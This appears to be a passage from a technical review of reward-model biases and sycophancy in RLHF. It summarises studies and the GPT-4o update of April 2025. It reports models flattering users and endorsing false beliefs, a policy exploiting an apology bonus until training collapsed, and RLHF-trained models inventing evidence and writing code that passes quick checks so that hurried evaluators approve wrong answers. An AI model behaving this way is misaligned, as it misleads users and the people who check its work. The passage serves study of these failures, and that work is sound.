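Long answers usually differ from short ones in other ways too, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the reward model relies on length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They paired the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

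One example is a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

The researchers tested 100 questions for each of five features. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions in which the user voices an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-technology research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise. This weakens the vagueness result somewhat, because they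 knew what the study was testing.

They then scored the same pairs with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

| Feature | What the altered version had more of | Reward models scored it higher | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | lists and similar formatting | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | broad claims with little detail | about 61% | much less often |
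| Length | words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | agreement with the user | a little less often than people | about 50% |

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance, while for lists they disagreed on 12.6%. Reward models and people favoured the sycophantic version about equally often, but on different questions, so they still disagreed on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

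Some of this disagreement arises because the human judges disagreed with each other. The winning side got 72% of the votes on average on the length pairs and 74% on the sycophancy pairs. Three judges voting by coin toss would average 75%, though the comparison is rough because the real judges could also call a tie. No reward model could match votes like these closely, so the overall rates in the table are more informative than the pair-by-pair disagreement. The judges agreed more about jargon (77%), lists (81%) and vagueness (86%).

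Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the answers directly, as in RLAIF, where a model supplies the comparisons. The models picked the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. For sycophancy, replacing human annotators with a language model would have made the training signal worse.

### Tracing the skew to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to find out where the reward models had picked up these tendencies. When only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on their own constructed pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward models favoured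 features that people, on balance, mildly disliked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify slight patterns in the data into firm preferences. Jargon fits this account well, since a lean of only 54.4% accompanied one of the largest errors. It also fits the calculation above, because jargon in ordinary data may accompany real technical detail, and a reward model can reward the jargon instead of the detail.

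The data explains the other features less well. Lists had the larger imbalance, but reward models' preferences matched people's most closely on lists, because people like them too. Human choices in the sample correlated with length, vagueness and sycophancy about as they did in the constructed pairs. People preferred the shorter answer in those pairs, so the sample doesn't obviously explain why a reward model would favour the longer one.

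### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

They tried to fix this by adding the comparisons that the data lack. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer as the loser. In the earlier formula, these pairs make $\Delta \ell$ negative while $\Delta q$ stays positive, so fitting them requires putting less weight on the feature. Between 500 and 1,000 examples per feature were enough for a further round of training.

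The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer first, barely changed.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement dropped by about 23 points, and jargon, where it dropped by about 17. Disagreement dropped by 3 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 for lists and sycophancy, but with only 100 pairs per feature, none of these three changes is distinguishable from zero. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they train a reward model to penalise it in general. This works for jargon, which people rarely wanted, but it can't train a reward model to recognise when a list is appropriate.

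A reward model trained against length, jargon and vagueness together scored the longer answer higher in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still above the human rate of 33.7%. It preferred the answer with more jargon in just over 23% of pairs, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

### Biases that persist in stronger reward models

Developers have since curated their data to remove known biases, especially length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models to see how well this had worked. Three were from the newer Skywork-V2 family, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. One was from AllenAI, and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

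The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, because their answers can be made longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words and a padded right answer of about 477. The DeBERTa model was no better than chance at telling the short right answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded right answer above the wrong one, so it was evidently rewarding length. Several of the newer models scored a right answer below a wrong one more often when the right answer was long. Training against the length bias had produced the opposite bias, so a length penalty that helps one reward model could harm another.

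When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers, all five reward models gave those answers lower scores. A reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding sure whether or not it is right.

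Reward models' results on multiple-choice questions also shifted by 2 to 28% depending on whether the correct option was A, B, C or D. Researchers already knew that language models have this weakness, but Fein and colleagues say nobody had studied it in reward models.

All five also rewarded agreement with users who were wrong. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. AllenAI's model, one of the strong newer ones, did so in 58%.

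### Rewarding the style of a model family

The last bias is harder to see. Fein and colleagues asked whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound like a particular language model. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models, and measured how probable each answer was according to ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For a model $m$ and answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the measure was

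$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

where $s$ is the log-probability per byte of text. A high value means that the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the other nine. Comparing with the others matters, because a fluent and predictable answer is probable under every model.

The average size of the correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1. For some pairings of a reward model and a language model, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, whether positive or negative, which corresponds to 4 to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers. The newest reward models were no better than the old one.

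The correlation with style that Fein and colleagues call contamination need not be a mistake, because if one family writes better answers, then answers typical of that family deserve higher scores. The result held when they changed the panel of models and the type of correlation, but neither check controls for quality. If it is a bias, it matters most when the policy and the reward model come from the same family, because the policy's reward may then be inflated from the start. Earlier work had found that RLHF works better when the two models share a base model, and Fein and colleagues suggest that style may be part of the reason.

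### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Instead of retraining, Fein and colleagues edited the reward models' internal representations. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers $h$, and typically computes the score as a weighted sum of them, $r = w \cdot h$. They averaged $h$ over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, took the difference between the averages and scaled it to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. They then subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

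$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p \qquad\text{so that}\qquad r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the score no longer depends on that direction. The method needs few examples and no training, but it also removes anything useful that lies along the same direction.

The edits mostly worked for length, hedging and position. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. After the hedging edit, each reward model tended to favour the plain answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged answer on questions it had got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length edit and did not change with the hedging edit.

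Editing the reward models improved a system's final answers only slightly, at least in mathematics. When the edited models picked the best of 64 answers to each problem, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The right strength of edit also varies between models. In a related test with answers labelled low, medium or high confidence, the full edit raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

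The edit could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is right, so a single direction for "agrees with the user" contains both the error and the useful signal. Fein and colleagues expect the same problem with model-family style, which they think is too entangled with content for a simple correction.

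### A policy that learned to apologise

Neither study of reward models trained a policy by reinforcement learning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. The policy exploited this pattern until the training run collapsed.

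With a low KL weight, a two-point bonus is enough to make a rare answer the usual one. A bonus for apologising is especially easy to exploit because an apology fits almost any prompt, whereas a policy can exploit a reward model's mistake about South African presidents only when a prompt asks about them.

Huang and colleagues give the run as a single example, without measurements, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often. They attribute the general problem to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy's answers drift away from those it was trained on.

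### When people approve wrong answers

Anyone who read a few samples from that run would have noticed the apologies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a worse possibility, in which the answers also mislead the people checking them.

The experiments used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

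For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena users' general preferences and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. For programming, they lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

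They then recruited 35 readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers the model gave before and after PPO training. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an answer, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

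| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, people approved more of the answers after training, but hardly more of the answers were correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The arguments became more consistent, and their evidence looked sounder even where the model had invented it. The programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the quick checks that people write.

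The evaluators tried as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, and the researchers also took it as a sign that their training code worked.

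The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about fifteen minutes' reading at an ordinary pace, so the time limits forced the evaluators to rely on the model's argument. The results therefore apply to people checking in a hurry. Much preference data comes from such people, but the people who set the passages' correct answers had no time limit.

### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the original study's code and experiments. They argue that major bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and that these bugs may explain much of the result. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

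The challenge concerns how the models were trained, so it leaves open whether ordinary RLHF would produce answers like these. One corrected experiment can't settle that for all three set-ups, but the challenge does mean that the rises of 18 to 24 points in wrongly approved answers are poor estimates of what RLHF normally does. Chandna and colleagues do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. A simple example of this is the robot hand in an early RLHF experiment that only appeared to grasp a ball.

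### Errors of the model and errors of the raters

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. $R^{*}$ is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. $R_{\text{human}}$ is the judgement that people give in practice, and $R_{\text{train}}$ is the score that the policy optimises. The total error is then the sum of two parts:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R^{*} = \big(R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{human}} - R^{*}\big)$$

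The first bracket is the reward model's error, which better data or a better network can shrink. The counterfactual pairs, for example, shrank it for jargon and vagueness, where reward models' preferences had differed from people's choices. The second bracket is the raters' error, which even a perfect reward model would reproduce exactly.

Suppose hurried raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits their preferences perfectly scores the wrong answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. More comparisons from the same raters only make that estimate more precise. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, a policy tuned with a KL weight of 0.25 gives the wrong one 84% of the time.

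Taking a majority vote reduces random errors but reinforces any error that most raters share. With three independent raters, the majority is right 78% of the time if each rater is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the first bracket (the gap between the reward and the evaluators' judgements) was small. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between two evaluators. A reward that imitated the evaluators more closely would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

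The two errors can be hard to separate. Fein and colleagues used correct answers as their standard and collected no human votes, so the low scores for hedged answers could reflect a fault in the reward models or annotators' preferences that the models learned accurately. Bharadwaj and colleagues did collect votes, but most of their questions have no correct answer. They found that people and reward models both favour lists. Whether people are wrong to do so depends on what the reader needs the answer for, which is not recorded in the votes or the scores.

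## Why does preference tuning make models agree with users who are wrong?

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is false. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when someone stops exercising, and adds that they think it does. It doesn't, but a sycophantic model tells them they are basically right. Preference tuning can produce this behaviour without anyone asking for it. If annotators tend to choose answers that confirm what the user believes, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and tuning then makes agreement more common.

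### How much do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. All five gave warmer feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. They often gave up right answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes, such as crediting John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

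Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

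Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held constant, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive. They also preferred truthful answers. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

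Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement directly against correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive answers endorsing them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts for each. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them personally.

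Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. As best-of-n sampling chose from more responses, up to 32, agreement with users' suggested answers and repetition of their mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that this reward model did not train out sycophancy, whereas one that strongly penalised it would have.

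A larger audit gives reason to doubt that raters simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. For three datasets of human choices, they had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
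|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena (by 23.4 percentage points) and HH-RLHF (by 3.4), but slightly less often in Community Alignment.

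This is consistent with the earlier regression, which also found a modest effect, and it suggests that much of the preference for agreement in human data is justified. A reward model trained on that data can still learn to reward agreement instead of correctness. If most of the agreeable answers agree with users who are right, "agree with the user" and "be correct" predict nearly the same choices, just as length and quality do when better answers are usually longer.

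### How tuning amplifies a small lean

A lean of a few percentage points sounds harmless, but tuning can enlarge it a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the tuned model endorses the belief with probability $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where both averages run over the reference model's answers. Subtracting the probability before tuning, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives

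$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so tuning makes agreement more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the reference model's answers. The same formula applies to apologies, bullet points or any other trait.

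For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(W_1 - W_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before tuning, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement earns one extra point of reward. When β is 1, answers that agree have a weight of $e$, or 2.72, and answers that correct the user have a weight of 1. The average weight is $0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52$, so tuning raises agreement by $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52$, or 24 percentage points, to about 54%. When β is 0.5, answers that agree have a weight of 7.39, and agreement rises to about 76%.

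| Agreement before tuning | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident of the facts is nearly immune, because it almost never agrees with a false belief and $p(1-p)$ is therefore close to zero. The bottom row of the table shows that this protection depends on mild optimisation. At β = 0.25, a model that agreed 1% of the time ends up agreeing more than a third of the time.

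When β is large, and optimisation therefore weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and the condition becomes simpler:

$$\text{change in agreement} \;\approx\; \frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

A developer then only has to compare the average rewards of agreeing answers and correcting answers. In the example, the formula predicts a rise of 2.1 percentage points at β = 10, which matches the exact result to one decimal place.

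Average rewards can be a misleading guide to the effect of harder optimisation, because the exponential then gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. For example, if every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 5 for being unusually charming, agreement has the lower average reward, 0.5. At β = 5, tuning slightly reduces the share of answers that agree, from 30% to 29%. At β = 1, where optimisation is harder, tuning raises that share to 71%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are in the charming style. If the rare high-scoring answers are corrections instead, harder optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreement has the higher average reward.

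Best-of-n also reweights the reference model's answers, but it uses an answer's rank instead of the exponential of its reward. If $U$ is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by $n\,U^{n-1}$. With 16 draws, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times more common, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Agreement increases if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the top-ranked answers.

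### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

Optimisation can't create a reward gap, only act on one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the annotators. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, say little about how the reward model should value agreement. The informative pairs have one of each. For those pairs, Shapira and colleagues define the annotators' tilt as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer:

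$$B \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{1 - P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices exactly and data are unlimited, the average reward gap equals $B$. The one-point bonus in the example then corresponds to annotators who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A much weaker preference still matters when optimisation is strong. Annotators who choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time produce a gap of 0.2 points, which raises agreement from 30% to 49% at β = 0.25. If the 59% preference for agreement in HH-RLHF also applied to false beliefs, which the audit gives reason to doubt, agreement would rise to 64%.

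The tilt is an average of log-odds, so a majority for agreement isn't enough to make it positive if annotators strongly dislike a few of the agreeing answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement lower on average.

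Real choices never fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough tilt still produces a gap. That tilt may have to be sizeable. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by two percentage points on average, the guarantee requires a tilt above $0.02/(0.1 \times 0.9)$, or 0.22, which is just more than the 55% lean provides.

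Annotators may favour agreement because they find an agreeing answer kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make sycophancy worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They did not test this, but the figures for invalid moral claims fit it. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and that dataset had by far the strongest lean towards agreement. However, its visitors and questions also differ from those in the other datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence.

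### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have such a gap. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

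The three reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% they gave the agreeing answers the higher average score. This proportion was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one.

Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the direction of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. The overall effect of optimisation therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise and others fall. The same Llama model was more sycophantic overall after PPO than before.

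The best-of-n result is a fair test of the theory because the answers that revealed the gap came from models other than the one being optimised. The 30 to 40% figure is less secure because the two instructions produced answers that differed in tone as well as substance. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have scored answers higher just for their more encouraging style. Also, not every prompt contained a real mistake. In one, the user asks the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

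### A penalty for agreement

If a reward gap causes the increase, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing answers should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues propose training on

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,g(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\;\beta \log\frac{W_1}{W_0}\right\}$$

In the running example, $W_1/W_0$ is $e^{1/\beta}$, so λ is exactly one point at any β. The penalty cancels the bonus, so agreement stays at 30%. In the charming-answers example, λ has to be about 1.8 at β = 1, even though agreeing answers had the lower average reward. When tuning would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

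This penalty leads to the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned policy, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. It therefore changes the other effects of tuning as little as possible. It does not make the model less sycophantic than the reference model, so any habit of agreeing that comes from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning remains.

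The penalty also needs information that is hard to get. A developer has to know which prompts contain false beliefs and detect whether each answer endorses them, even if the answer only hints at agreement. Training then pushes the policy towards agreeing answers that the detector misses. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value of λ that holds agreement steady on average. Agreement can then still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

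They did not train a model with the penalty. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had already shown in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It is still unclear whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

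In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account, from 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once to rate answers in reinforcement learning, and the result depends on how those signals are weighted. The update combined several changes, including the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

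OpenAI published no weights or measurements, but Shapira and colleagues' result shows how such a shift could have a large effect. For example, the main signal might score correcting a false belief 1 point higher than agreeing with it, while the thumbs ratings score agreeing 2 points higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, correcting would score 0.7 points higher overall, but with weights of 60% and 40%, agreeing would score 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.25, a model that agreed 30% of the time before tuning would agree about 3% of the time after tuning with the first weights and about 49% with the second.

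The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

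If users tend to approve of agreement, a sycophantic model will pass a trial in which they choose the model they prefer, for the same reason that training produced it. The expert testers were the only check that relied on neither users' approval nor a fixed set of test questions.

OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, but the company described it as an early assessment of several simultaneous changes and didn't report retraining the model with any one of them removed. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It has since changed the training as well. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the GPT-5 system card from later in 2025 describes a post-training reward signal that targets sycophancy.

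### Agreement without human raters

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or from models, which might avoid annotators' biases. Whether it does depends on what the rules reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for a model judge, based on values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but the instructions Claude wrote for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

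They then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model against 20 such sets of instructions, and against 20 opposite sets that played the same values down. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% when the judge was neutral. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the average gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

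These effects are small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Of twenty values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows how an innocuous instruction can make a model agree with users more, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

Training can also increase sycophancy when no judge compares or scores the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' answers in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then trained GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model to imitate the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons or reward.

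On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 5.4 points on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London", about the capital of France) and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

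Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one test. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that merely instructing two models to be warm also raised their error rates, though less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may also have differed in other ways.

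They hypothesise that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit also learns the other. If so, annotators could make a model sycophantic just by preferring friendly answers, even if they never preferred a false one. This would also help explain why Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. However, the warmth study can't show what preference tuning adds, because all five models had already been through their developers' own training.

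### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, and some Claude models were among the lowest. This wide range suggests developers can largely train out this kind of sycophancy, at least on single messages, although the study doesn't identify which differences in training are responsible.

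The models agreed more readily with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Across the 14 models, the average agreement rate was 34.2% for those users and 14.0% for users who welcomed disagreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The profiles were synthetic and the messages adversarial, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday conversations.

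Most of the available figures for newer models come from the developers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Over roughly 4,000 investigations per model, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. Anthropic's definition covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could score well on the audit and still give way to a user who insists on something false.

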